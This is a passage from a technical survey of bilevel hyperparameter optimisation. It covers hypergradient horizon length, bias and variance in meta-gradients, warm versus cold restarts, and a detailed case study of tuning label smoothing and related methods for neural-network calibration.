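A long horizon causes the opposite problem. The effect of λ on an early training step passes through all the later steps, and each of them multiplies it by I − αH, where H is the Hessian at that step. In a direction with curvature h, the factor is 1 − αh. The effect shrinks if αh is between 0 and 2. It grows if the curvature is negative, which is common before a network reaches a minimum, or if the learning rate is so high that αh is above 2.

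A factor slightly above one compounds quickly. If αh = −0.01, the factor is 1.01, and the effect grows about 2.7 times over 100 steps and about 21,000 times over 1,000. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) explains that such products remain stable while every factor is below one in magnitude, but that larger factors can make the process diverge or become chaotic. In a chaotic training run, a tiny change in λ leads to very different final weights.

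An exploding hypergradient may be correct. If a weight's derivative with respect to λ is 21,000, linear extrapolation predicts that changing λ by 0.001 moves the weight by 21. But the relationship stops being linear long before that, so the derivative holds only for changes far smaller than any practical outer step.

The BOTH study found that hypergradient estimates get worse in longer runs on the same small benchmark where it found the shifted optimum. As runs got longer, the estimates grew too large and pointed less and less in the true direction, while the shift in the apparent optimum shrank to zero. Simulating more steps therefore gave a better objective but a worse estimate of its gradient.

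Short runs had accurate gradients but the wrong optimum, probably because most of the tested settings of λ were far from both the short-run optimum and the correct one. From that distance, the directions toward the two optima would be nearly the same. The difference would matter mainly near the end of the outer run.

Replacing the Hessian with zero but keeping the mixed derivative made the estimates more stable, since every factor then equals 1. The study also clips any gradient longer than ten times its initial length. Clipping prevents a single large update from ruining λ, but it doesn't correct the gradient's direction.

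### Bias and variance in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of error, because λ also changes the data. A different loss produces a different agent, which takes different actions and so collects different experience. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, measured how this interacts with window length. (A meta-gradient is a hypergradient by another name.)

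Vuorio and colleagues ran their main test on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They tuned two parameters, the learning rates for the early and late parts of training. They compared estimates from windows of different lengths with a precise reference at 25 points near the optimum.

Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though not steadily, and may have increased it for some estimates. Variance grew rapidly with window length. The only unbiased estimate based on backpropagation covered the whole training run and included a correction for the changing data. Its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-step window without the correction, partly because the one-step estimate was about ten times too small, which also made its variance smaller.

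The variance of the correction grows with the size of the agent's training batches (the inner batches), even though larger batches usually reduce noise. Larger outer batches still reduce the variance.

In a second test, agents searched a grid for rewards that changed places every 6,400 steps. Window length largely determined which local optimum the outer loop found. The data correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by perturbing λ at random and comparing the results, quickly found good settings but then drifted away from them. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every method they tested had severe drawbacks, though their test problems were small and they had limited compute for tuning.

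Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, in *One Step at a Time*, also found that using several steps gives a better signal on average but much higher variance. To address this, they combine hypergradients from different numbers of steps in a single update.

### Picking T

A good first step is to train a few models to completion at different values of λ and record the safety target at regular checkpoints. The horizon should be long enough that the ranking of the models no longer changes, which for penalties A and B means more than 690 steps. Doubling T and checking whether λ changes takes less compute but is less reliable, because going from 100 steps to 200, or even from 300 to 600, would still select A.

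Next comes the noise. Computing the hypergradient several times at the same λ, with different random seeds and batches, shows how much it varies. If the compute budget allows C simulated training steps per outer update, it pays for C/T independent runs, and averaging them gives an expected squared error of

$$b(T)^2+\frac{T\,v(T)}{C},$$

where b(T) is the bias and v(T) the variance of a single run. A longer horizon costs twice here, because v(T) tends to grow and there are fewer runs to average. A larger budget supports a longer horizon. If the shortest horizon with a stable ranking already gives estimates that point in unrelated directions, unrolling is the wrong method for the problem, at least at that budget.

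T can change during meta-optimization. The BOTH study starts with one or two steps and adds another whenever both F and λ nearly stop changing, up to a maximum of ten. This saves compute early on, when a rough direction is good enough. But ten steps can't reveal an effect that takes 690 steps to appear, so the maximum should come from the checkpoint test.

T = 1 is also unsuitable for some optimizers. Adam's first step after a reset depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component, and a small change in λ rarely flips a sign. When λ appears only in the training loss, the one-step hypergradient is therefore close to zero and mostly noise. The study recommends simulating two steps in that case.

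Another option is to vary the horizon at random. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for training neural networks that act as optimizers. The usual choice is log-uniform sampling, which makes a horizon between 100 and 1,000 steps as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. If horizons range from 100 to 10,000 steps, every run includes the first 100 steps, but only about 15% get past step 5,000.

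Huang and colleagues put more compute into late training by saving the state where a run reached its lowest loss and starting some later runs from there. Doing this aggressively from the beginning made the gradients larger and noisier and destabilized the outer loop. They fixed this by having the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first and gradually reducing that guidance. Someone tuning a safety loss could start from a standard loss in the same way, and add late-training windows only once the early ones give stable updates.

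## Restarting the model or continuing from its current weights

At each outer update, the simulated training run can start from the initial weights (a cold start) or from the weights the previous update left (a warm start). If the training loss is strongly convex, this choice affects only how much compute is needed, because full training reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Large networks have many minima, so the choice can determine which λ the outer loop finds and whether that λ works for any other model.

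### Many models with the same training loss

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways. Some of these solutions have different weights but compute the same function, so F is the same for each. Swapping two hidden units has this effect. In their paper on overparameterized networks, El Khoury and colleagues avoid such duplicates by treating the trained function as the solution, instead of the weights. But two networks can also agree on every training example and behave differently on other inputs. F measures behavior on those other inputs, so it is not a function of λ until some rule picks one of the networks.

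Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ for requests about weapons and w₂ for requests about malware, and 1 is the ideal value of both. The training set has room for only one safe answer, and λ decides whether it is about weapons (A) or malware (B):

$$g_A=\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2,\qquad g_B=\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2 .$$

Each model is a point in the plane, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. Under A, every model on the vertical line w₁ = 1 has zero training loss, and F depends on the model's distance from the point (1, 1). The optimistic rule picks the model on the line closest to (1, 1), and the pessimistic rule picks the one farthest away. Gradient descent on this loss moves straight toward the line, so a cold start leads to the model on the line closest to the initial weights, and a warm start leads to the one closest to the current weights.

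| Rule | Model under A | F |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Pessimistic, with w₂ between −1 and 1 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Cold start from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Warm start from (0, 1), after training on B | (1, 1) | 0 |

The warm-started model has learned both answers, although it could learn at most one under each value of λ used in its training. A new model trained under the final λ learns (1, 0), which handles only weapons.

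### What each rule does to the outer objective

Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, argue that neither of the classical rules, optimistic or pessimistic, describes ordinary tuning. Both assume that F determines which minimum training reaches, but training is not supposed to have access to the outer-loop data.

Under the pessimistic rule, a best λ may not exist. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example in which F = λ² + w² and training chooses w between 0 and 1 to minimize −λw. Any negative λ gives w = 0 and F = λ². At λ = 0 every w is a minimum, so the pessimistic F is 1. F therefore approaches 0 as λ approaches 0 from below, but no λ gives F = 0.

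That training loss is convex but not strongly convex. In their paper on uniformly convex losses, Wu and colleagues cite a proof that F can be discontinuous in this situation and may have no stationary points, leaving a hypergradient method with no point to converge to.

In *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the usual definition of F "unsettled" for nonconvex training, because nobody can reliably find the global minimum. They define F through a fixed training algorithm with a fixed start and step size, which is essentially a cold start. F is then a function of λ, but it can jump. If a valley in the training loss disappears as λ changes, a run that used to end there ends somewhere else. Jiang and colleagues smooth out the jumps by averaging F over small random changes in λ.

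With a warm start, F depends on the current weights as well as on λ. Arbel and Mairal describe the process as a game in which the outer loop improves λ given the current weights, and training then improves the weights given λ. The game ends when neither can be improved given the other. The resulting λ isn't guaranteed to work well with other starting weights.

Training for longer between outer updates doesn't solve this. Vicol and colleagues show that gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same possible end points with one training step per update as with full training. Extra steps don't move the weights in directions where the training loss is flat, so they don't return the weights to where a new model would end up.

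### How outer-loop data gets into the weights

Vicol and colleagues demonstrated the effect with dataset distillation. Here λ is a small synthetic training set, and F is the loss that a model trained only on λ has on the original data. Since the model never trains on the original data, one might expect λ to store everything the model learns about that data.

In their simplest test, the original data formed two concentric rings, one for each class, and λ was the position of two synthetic points, one per class. They alternated single updates of the points and of a small neural network. Over thousands of updates, the points traced out the boundary between the rings, and the network fitted the whole path. Its final outer loss was almost as low as that of a network trained directly on the original data. But a new network trained on the final two points separated the rings poorly, as did networks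 trained on the pairs from earlier in the run.

Two points have only four coordinates at any moment, but over 7,000 updates the network is trained on 28,000 coordinates, which the outer loop has adjusted using the original data. This is how such a small λ can pass so much information to the network.

The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and a linear classifier. λ was a single synthetic image with a soft label, which can spread its weight over several digits. Under cold start, the label quickly settled on a mixture of three digits, but under warm start it kept changing, so the classifier eventually trained on all ten.

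The table gives accuracy in percent. Each distillation entry shows the result with 1 and with 10 synthetic examples. In the data-augmentation test, λ was a linear network that transformed the images before they reached the classifier, which was trained on only 50 images.

| Task and dataset | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, MNIST | 30.7 / 89.1 | 90.8 / 97.5 | 12.9 / 17.1 |
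| Distillation, FashionMNIST | 33.2 / 83.0 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 7.0 / 12.6 |
| Distillation, CIFAR-10 | 17.6 / 46.9 | 50.3 / 59.8 | 10.2 / 8.9 |
| Augmentation, MNIST | 84.86 | 92.81 | 9.15 |
| Augmentation, FashionMNIST | 84.04 | 89.51 | 25.32 |
| Augmentation, CIFAR-10 | 45.38 | 59.30 | 11.12 |

All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy, and most of the retrained models score close to that. The cold-start models do far better. With ten synthetic MNIST examples, a new model reaches 89.1% when trained with the λ from the cold start, but only 17.1% with the λ from the warm start. If the weights already contain what the model learned from earlier values of λ, keeping that information in the final λ doesn't improve the outer objective.

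These accuracies come from the data the outer loop used, so the warm-start column may also overstate performance on new data. Vicol and colleagues warn that warm start can overfit the outer-loop data even with few tuned parameters.

### When retraining works anyway

Distillation is an extreme case because λ is the entire training set. For ordinary regularization settings, the evidence is mixed.

In *Self-Tuning Networks*, MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2019) tuned a single dropout rate, the fraction of a network's units that training randomly switches off at each step. They updated the rate while training a small language model and measured test perplexity, where lower is better.

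| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rate from a grid search (0.68) | 83.19 |
| Warm-started run | 79.02 |
| New model with the run's final rate (0.78) | 86.90 |
| New model with the run's whole schedule | 79.93 |

The final dropout rate was worse than the one from the grid search, but the schedule worked almost as well on a new model as in the original run. MacKay and colleagues explain that a low dropout rate helps early in training and a higher one helps later. The path of λ was therefore useful, but its last value was misleading. Replaying the path also works in the example with two safe answers, since a new model that trains on B and then on A reaches (1, 1). Anyone who might want to reuse a warm-started loss should therefore save λ at every update. A saved schedule may still fail for a model that learns at a different speed.

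Luketina and colleagues found the opposite. Models retrained with the final noise levels and weight penalties from T1–T2 mostly did somewhat better than the warm-started ones, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They also saw no sign of overfitting to the outer-loop data, though they tuned at most 20 parameters.

Vicol and colleagues suggest the type of setting may explain the difference. A weight penalty also tends to erase the memory, because it pulls weights toward zero even in directions that the training examples don't constrain. But this is slow, and with a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, an unconstrained weight takes about 14,000 steps to shrink by half.

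### Selecting a model before differentiating

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to make the optimistic rule usable for large networks. They study training losses whose minima form a single smooth, connected surface, and prove that F is differentiable at any λ for which one model on the surface is strictly the best. If two models tie, F can have a kink, because a tiny change in λ can switch which one is chosen.

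The hypergradient formula stays almost the same, except that the Hessian's pseudoinverse replaces its inverse, which doesn't exist when there are flat directions. The pseudoinverse ignores those directions, which loses nothing at the selected model because F is already at its lowest along the surface.

Their method trains several candidate models, keeps the one with the lowest F and computes the hypergradient at that model. They used it to choose the mixture of ten sources of math training data for language models, then fine-tuned with the learned mixture in a separate run. On a test of grade-school math problems, Qwen-2-7B scored 82.0%, compared with 68.5% when the method used only one candidate. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gained only about one point. Results from a separate run are the right kind of evidence for a learned mixture, but the comparison used a single random seed and each candidate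 differed by just one training step, so it is hard to tell how much selecting among candidates contributed.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 shows why the separate run matters. The method chose how to mix Chinese and English training data, and settled on 51.4% Chinese, almost an even split. Yet its model had a test loss of 2.298, against 2.407 for a model trained on the even split. A shift of 1.4 percentage points seems too small to explain that difference, and most of it more likely came from how the method trained and selected the weights.

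The optimistic rule also has a basic weakness for anyone who wants to reuse λ, because selecting the best model by its outer score can hide a failure that a retrained model would have. In the example with two safe answers, the rule gives both A and B a perfect score, although a new model trained on either would have F = 0.5.

### Shipping the model or reusing the loss

A developer who plans to ship the warm-started model can accept a λ that works for no other model, and the outer-loop data may even have made this one safer. The developer still needs to measure the safety target on those exact weights, with data that the outer loop never used. A low F is not enough, because the weights may contain information from the outer-loop data. The new measurement would provide little evidence about whether a replacement later trained from scratch will be safe.

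Anyone who wants to reuse the loss, for example by publishing it as a recipe for safe fine-tuning, needs to test it by retraining from several different sets of initial weights. The warm-started model's score is very weak evidence that the loss will work from other weights, as the fall from 97.5% to 17.1% shows. Testing that model carefully on new data doesn't help either, because it evaluates the model's weights rather than the loss.

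The main argument for warm start is that it requires fewer training steps. Vicol and colleagues needed 1,000 to 10,000 steps for each cold start, even with small models. At 5,000 steps each, 1,000 outer updates would take 5 million training steps, compared with 10,000 for a warm-started run with ten steps between updates. Mehmood and colleagues also note that starting from the previous solution greatly reduces the steps needed to reach a given accuracy.

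Warm starts can also make the outer optimization smoother. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* compared warm starts with restarts on a small problem whose training loss has several valleys that move as λ changes. Warm-started training crossed fewer barriers between valleys throughout the outer run.

Cold start and warm start go through the same values of λ if the training loss is strongly convex, training runs to completion, and the hypergradients are exact. In that case, cold start wastes compute. Those conditions don't hold for a large language model, but thousands of cold starts may take too much compute. If so, warm start is a reasonable way to produce a model to ship.

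Continuing from the current weights doesn't always produce the best model. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) studied ordinary training without an outer loop. Image classifiers that had first trained on half of the data did worse on new images than classifiers trained from scratch. Some training settings closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as starting over, apparently because training had to overwrite what the networks had learned.

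If the objective will be reused, the large amount of compute that cold start needs doesn't justify skipping the retraining test. In the example above, retraining five models would take 25,000 steps, or 0.5% of the steps in a full cold-start run.

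## A worked case: tuning for calibration

The label-smoothing scheme of Bohdal and colleagues uses nearly every kind of approximation covered so far, and any of them could move the optimum. The tuned networks were still well calibrated, and the published comparisons are detailed enough for us to work out much of the reason.

### One update, step by step

An update of the smoothing level λ goes like this:

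1. Draw a batch of training images and a separate batch of outer-loop images.
2. Soften the training labels with the current λ and compute the usual classification loss.
3. Take one simulated gradient step on that loss, moving only the network's final layer.
4. Compute the surrogate on the outer-loop images, using unsmoothed labels.
5. Differentiate through the simulated step and update λ with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001.

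Separately, the whole network takes an ordinary training step with momentum, and the next update continues from the new weights.

| Choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Surrogate for ECE | Its minimum may lie somewhere else |
| Outer batches of 128 | Chance gaps create a noise floor that depends on λ |
| One simulated step | Smoothing that helps immediately beats smoothing that helps later |
| Frozen features | The hypergradient leaves out the effect of smoothing on the rest of the network |
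| Warm start | λ suits the current weights and may not suit a new network |

### Making calibration error differentiable

The surrogate, called DECE (differentiable ECE), softens both the sorting into groups and the verdict on whether each prediction is right.

Each prediction belongs partly to all 15 groups, with shares that depend on its confidence. A prediction with confidence 0.01 above the boundary between two groups counts about 73% toward the upper group and 27% toward the lower one. A prediction in the middle of a group counts about 93% toward that group.

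For correctness, DECE estimates the rank R of the right class y among the network's outputs z:

$$R=1+\sum_{k\ne y}\sigma\bigl(100\,(z_k-z_y)\bigr),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\max(0,\;2-R).$$

The sigmoid σ is close to 1 if class k has a higher output than the correct class, and close to 0 if it has a lower one. If no other class has a higher output than the correct one, R and the accuracy are both 1. If one does, R is 2 and the accuracy is 0. The factor of 100 makes the sigmoid nearly flat except where two outputs are almost tied. The hypergradient therefore lowers DECE mostly by moving confidence toward the measured accuracy, and rarely by changing the accuracy.

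Bohdal and colleagues compared DECE with ECE at many points during ordinary training and found a correlation close to 1. This suggests that DECE tracks ECE well in ordinarily trained networks, but the comparison didn't include networks tuned to have a low DECE, where the surrogate is most likely to fail. The tuned networks' ECE on test images is better evidence.

### What the single step computes

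For label smoothing, the one-step hypergradient is simple enough to write out. The derivative of the training loss with respect to the output for class k is the predicted probability minus the smoothed target. Differentiating that with respect to λ leaves y_k − 1/K, which doesn't depend on the prediction at all. Let h_i be the features that the final layer receives for training image i, and y_i the image's class. Ignoring the final layer's bias terms, a step of size α on n training images gives

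$$G=-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i,\,j}(h_i\cdot h_j)\;\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{j,\,y_i}},$$

where j runs over the outer-loop images. (The 1/K drops out because adding the same amount to every output changes neither confidence nor rank.)

The product h_i · h_j is large when two images have similar features. So λ rises if a higher output for class y_i would increase calibration error on outer-loop images that resemble training image i, as it would when the network is overconfident about those images. λ falls when the network is underconfident about them.

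The scheme therefore works much like a thermostat. It keeps measuring the current network and correcting λ, so it doesn't need to predict what a smoothing level will do over 350 epochs. The tiny effect of one step also matters little, because Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient. With 40,000 training images there are about 313 updates per epoch, so λ could go from 0 to 0.5 in less than two epochs if the gradient's sign stayed the same.

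Such a crude hypergradient probably works here because label smoothing affects confidence quickly and predictably. The argument wouldn't apply to a hyperparameter whose early and late effects have opposite signs.

### The results

The table gives test ECE in percent, averaged over three repetitions. "Tuned" means each class has its own smoothing level. Temperature scaling is a much simpler remedy. After ordinary training, it divides all the network's outputs by one number chosen on held-out data.

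| Data and network | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | Brier loss | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 4.23 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 4.20 | 1.20 | 1.95 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 4.36 | 1.42 | 2.44 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.37 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 8.79 | 5.47 | 5.19 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 12.56 | 2.51 | 4.82 | 3.31 |
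| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 17.19 | 3.37 | 5.94 | 4.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 12.39 | 3.08 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| Newsgroup posts | 16.96 | 2.91 | 16.13 | 5.08 |
| Movie-review sentences | 5.15 | 2.91 | 4.45 | 4.24 |

Tuning beat standard cross-entropy training every time, and it beat the Brier loss everywhere except on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. But temperature scaling had a lower ECE than tuning in six of the ten rows and added almost no computation, whereas tuning raised the training time for ResNet18 from 2.8 hours to 10.1. Bohdal and colleagues argue that temperature scaling isn't always possible, and that it works poorly when the data change after training. With only three repetitions, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence for either method.

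On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, test error rose from 22.85% to 24.04%. At least part of the increase comes from the data split, because the tuned networks trained on 80% of the original training images and the others on 90%. When Bohdal and colleagues retrained with the final smoothing levels on 90%, the error was 23.06%.

Tuning helped less when measured by adaptive calibration error, which puts equal numbers of predictions in each group, whereas ECE uses equal ranges of confidence. Tuning reduced ResNet18's adaptive calibration error on CIFAR-10 only from 4.21% to 2.94%, and the Brier loss did better than tuning on all four CIFAR-10 networks. The smaller gain suggests that λ overfit to ECE to some extent, though Bohdal and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that it did not. Most CIFAR-10 predictions fall in ECE's highest-confidence group, where overconfident and underconfident predictions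 can cancel out. Adaptive calibration error divides these predictions among several groups. On CIFAR-100, where confidences are more spread out, the two measures agree closely.

The outer-loop images can differ from the training images. In another experiment, Bohdal and colleagues corrupted the outer-loop images with noise, blur and similar effects, then tested on 22 held-out combinations of corruption type and severity. Average ECE fell from 13.79% with clean outer-loop images to 9.42%, but the other methods in the comparison had not used any corrupted images. When every method also trained on corrupted images, average ECE was 2.76% with tuning and 3.13% with a fixed smoothing level of 0.05. Worst-case ECE was 10.72% with tuning and 5.81% with focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already predicts confidently.

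### How much the calibration objective contributed

Bohdal and colleagues also swapped the outer objective while keeping the rest of the scheme. All the runs in this table used ResNet18.

| Outer objective | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 4.23 | 4.99 | 8.79 | 22.85 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.54 | 5.17 | 4.66 | 24.27 |
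| DECE | 1.37 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 24.04 |
| MMCE | 37.69 | 5.30 | 26.14 | 23.94 |

With ordinary cross-entropy as the outer objective, the scheme achieved 94% of the improvement in ECE on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. The remaining difference on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between repetitions. The difference on CIFAR-100 is larger and probably real.

The formula for G shows why. The derivative of cross-entropy, averaged over similar images, is roughly confidence minus accuracy. DECE uses the sign of the same gap within each group. Both objectives therefore raise λ when the network is overconfident on held-out images and lower it when underconfident. Most of the benefit comes from using *some* reasonable held-out objective to control the smoothing.

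The comparison includes only one fixed smoothing level, 0.05, so it is unclear how much of the gain a search over five or ten fixed levels would have achieved.

DECE does much worse as part of the training loss than as the meta-objective. Adding it directly to cross-entropy gave an ECE of 3.80% on CIFAR-10 and doubled the test error to 10.24%. A calibration term in the training loss can change every weight, and some of those changes reduce accuracy. In the bilevel version, it affects the weights only through the smoothing levels, so it can do much less damage.

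### The MMCE failure

In the last row of the table, using MMCE (maximum mean calibration error) as F made ECE about nine times worse on CIFAR-10 and barely changed test error, even though researchers designed MMCE as a differentiable calibration objective. MMCE measures calibration without grouping predictions. It compares pairs of predictions and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence.

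The CIFAR-10 network was right 94.7% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 5.3 points of the 37.69-point calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, which puts the average confidence somewhere between 57% and 68%. A smoothing level of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 would produce that. The network's confidence had become almost useless for telling sure predictions from doubtful ones, but someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed this because the network still usually picked the right class.

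Either the surrogate or the gradient could be at fault. If MMCE is lowest at heavy smoothing, the outer loop minimized it correctly and the surrogate is the problem, but if MMCE is lowest at light smoothing, the one-step hypergradient pushed λ the wrong way. The same gradient method worked with two other objectives, which suggests that the surrogate is at fault, but the bias in a one-step hypergradient can depend on F.

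The underconfidence may come from how the calibration measure was weighted. For their ordinary MMCE baseline, Bohdal and colleagues use a weighted version that gives the wrong predictions as a group the same total weight as the right ones, however rare mistakes are. If the outer loop used this version too, a network that is right 95% of the time would be treated as if it were right half the time, and confidence near 50% would look about right. The CIFAR-100 result fits this explanation, since it implies an average confidence of about 50% if that network was also underconfident throughout. This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to test.

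The easiest check is to record MMCE on the whole outer-loop set during the run. If MMCE falls while ECE rises, MMCE is a poor surrogate for ECE. If both rise, the gradient is pointing in the wrong direction.

A second check, which needs no hypergradient, is to train a few networks at fixed smoothing levels, say 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and compute both measures for each. If MMCE is lowest near 0.5, the problem is the surrogate. If it is lowest near 0.05, the next step is to compare the one-step hypergradient with the actual change in MMCE between two nearby levels.

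### The result is a schedule

The learned smoothing changes throughout training, most visibly when the learning rate drops after epochs 150 and 250. On CIFAR-100, it starts high and ends much lower. Each drop in the learning rate changes how confident the network is, so the smoothing changes as one would expect if it were adjusting to that confidence.

So the final λ is only the last point of a schedule. To test it on its own, Bohdal and colleagues trained new ResNet18 networks with the final levels fixed from the start. The table shows test ECE in percent.

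| Smoothing | CIFAR-10, tuned during training | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-100, tuned during training | CIFAR-100, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 1.49 | 1.42 | 3.94 | 5.44 |
| One level per class | 1.37 | 1.10 | 3.43 | 6.37 |

On CIFAR-10, where the schedule was fairly steady, the final levels worked at least as well on a new network. On CIFAR-100, retraining with the per-class levels lost more than half of the improvement and ended only slightly better than the 6.87% from a fixed level of 0.05. The per-class version did better than the other during training but worse after retraining, so its extra parameters had probably adapted to one particular run.

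MacKay and colleagues found the same pattern with dropout, where replaying the whole schedule on a new model preserved most of the benefit. Bohdal and colleagues didn't try replaying the schedule with smoothing. Until someone does, their CIFAR-100 result supports using the tuned network or rerunning the whole procedure, but not publishing the final smoothing levels as settings for training new models.

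### A separate setting for every example

Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, kept the one-step method and changed both the tuned parameters and the surrogate. Their training loss is focal loss,

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p ,$$

where p is the probability of the right class. A larger γ reduces the weight of examples the network already gets right with confidence. A small second network, the γ-Net, looks at the main network's features for each image and outputs a γ for it. λ is then the set of weights in the γ-Net.

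Wang and Golebiowski's surrogate is a smoothed ECE, which estimates the accuracy at a given confidence as a weighted average over predictions with similar confidence, using a kernel width of 0.01. An infinitely narrow kernel would turn this measure into absolute error, not the Brier score as they write, because their formula takes absolute differences. Absolute error isn't a proper score. If a prediction is right with probability 0.7, its expected absolute error at confidence q is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1 rather than q = 0.7. In a batch of 128, predictions below the high confidences where most predictions cluster may have no neighbors within 0.01, in which case the surrogate rewards overconfidence. A wider kernel or larger batches would reduce the problem.

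Over five runs with ResNet18, ECE fell from 4.06% to 2.14% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.38% to 1.94% on CIFAR-100, while test error rose by 0.6 and 1.1 points. Using DECE as the surrogate instead of the smoothed ECE gave almost the same results (2.26% and 1.88%). Learning γ without the calibration objective gave an ECE of 2.18% on CIFAR-10 and 3.04% on CIFAR-100, though test error on CIFAR-100 varied widely between runs. As in the earlier ablation, the calibration objective added little on the easier dataset and more on the harder one.

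In their comparison, Wang and Golebiowski also reran one variant of *Meta-Calibration*, using adapted code, and got much worse calibration than Bohdal and colleagues had reported. The variant tunes a penalty for each weight in the final layer. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 4.11%, no better than standard training, compared with 1.33% originally. On CIFAR-100 it was 7.31%, compared with 3.61%. Temperature scaling also did much worse in the rerun, at 3.08% instead of 1.16% on CIFAR-10, so the cause may be a difference in setup rather than a fault in the method. Neither set of results is conclusive about how well the method works, and the rerun didn't include tuned label smoothing.

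The paper did include two fixed smoothing levels, which partly make up for the missing control. On CIFAR-10, a level of 0.05 gave an ECE of 2.90% and 0.1 gave 7.57%. On CIFAR-100, 0.05 gave 8.11% and 0.1 did better, with 4.75%. A badly chosen level can therefore be worse than no smoothing, and any claim that a second optimization is worthwhile should rest on a comparison with the best fixed level for the same dataset.

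### Weighting the training examples

*Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (Sanguin, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2025) tuned one weight per training example and simulated several training steps per update. Its outer objective is the log loss of the network's confidence, treated as a forecast of whether the network's prediction is right.

With two classes, this is the same as ordinary log loss, because the probability of the true class is the confidence if the prediction is right and one minus the confidence if it is wrong. Three of the five datasets have two classes, so on those the outer objective is essentially cross-entropy on held-out data, which did nearly as well as DECE in the ablation above.

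Sanguin and colleagues compared their method with standard training and with isotonic regression, which uses a flexible increasing function to adjust confidences after training. The first four datasets are artificial.

| Dataset | Standard ECE | Isotonic regression ECE | Tuned ECE | Accuracy, standard → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs, less overlap | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| Blobs, more overlap | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 87.6% → 85.9% |
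| Spirals, less overlap | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 91.0% → 92.3% |
| Spirals, more overlap | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 81.5% → 80.1% |
| Blood alcohol | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 98.9% → 99.4% |

The larger improvements look real, but the study doesn't report how much results vary between runs. With 1,000 test points per dataset, differences such as 0.023 against 0.017 could well be due to chance. The method also tunes 700 weights on only 300 outer-loop examples, so λ could easily overfit, and the study doesn't test retraining with the learned weights.

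The weights themselves make sense. On the blobs with more overlap, examples near the center of a cluster ended with a weight of about 1, and those near a boundary ended with 0.5 or less. The trained network then had wider regions of low confidence where the clusters overlap. It is unclear whether this would work on a large dataset, because giving ambiguous examples a low weight could also give rare but important ones a low weight.

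### When both levels share one loss

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, October 2026) also describes calibration as a bilevel problem. In the simplest version of its method, λ is the network's final layer and w is everything below it. But both levels use cross-entropy loss, computed on the same training batch. The only change from ordinary training is a lower learning rate for the final layer than for the rest.

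If F and g are the same function, training w to a minimum makes ∇_wF zero, because it is the same gradient as ∇_wg. The indirect term of the hypergradient then vanishes, leaving

$$\frac{dF}{d\lambda}=\nabla_\lambda g(w^*,\lambda),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \min_\lambda\min_w g(w,\lambda)=\min_{\lambda,\,w}g(w,\lambda).$$

The right side is ordinary joint training. Dropping the indirect term causes no bias here, but there is also no separate calibration objective, and the gradient uses no held-out data. Kalampalikis and colleagues argue that a network has many equally good minima and that the calibrator should influence which one training reaches. But in this setup, two minima with the same training loss also have the same outer loss, so the objective doesn't favor the better calibrated one. Any preference for it must come from the learning rates.

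The method still works fairly well. These are averages over five runs of a ResNet101, with accuracy first and log loss second:

| Dataset | Standard training | With temperature scaling | Two learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0%, 2.98 | 65.0%, 1.78 | 70.5%, 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5%, 0.64 | 90.5%, 0.38 | 89.9%, 0.38 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.8%, 0.32 | 95.8%, 0.19 | 95.8%, 0.16 |

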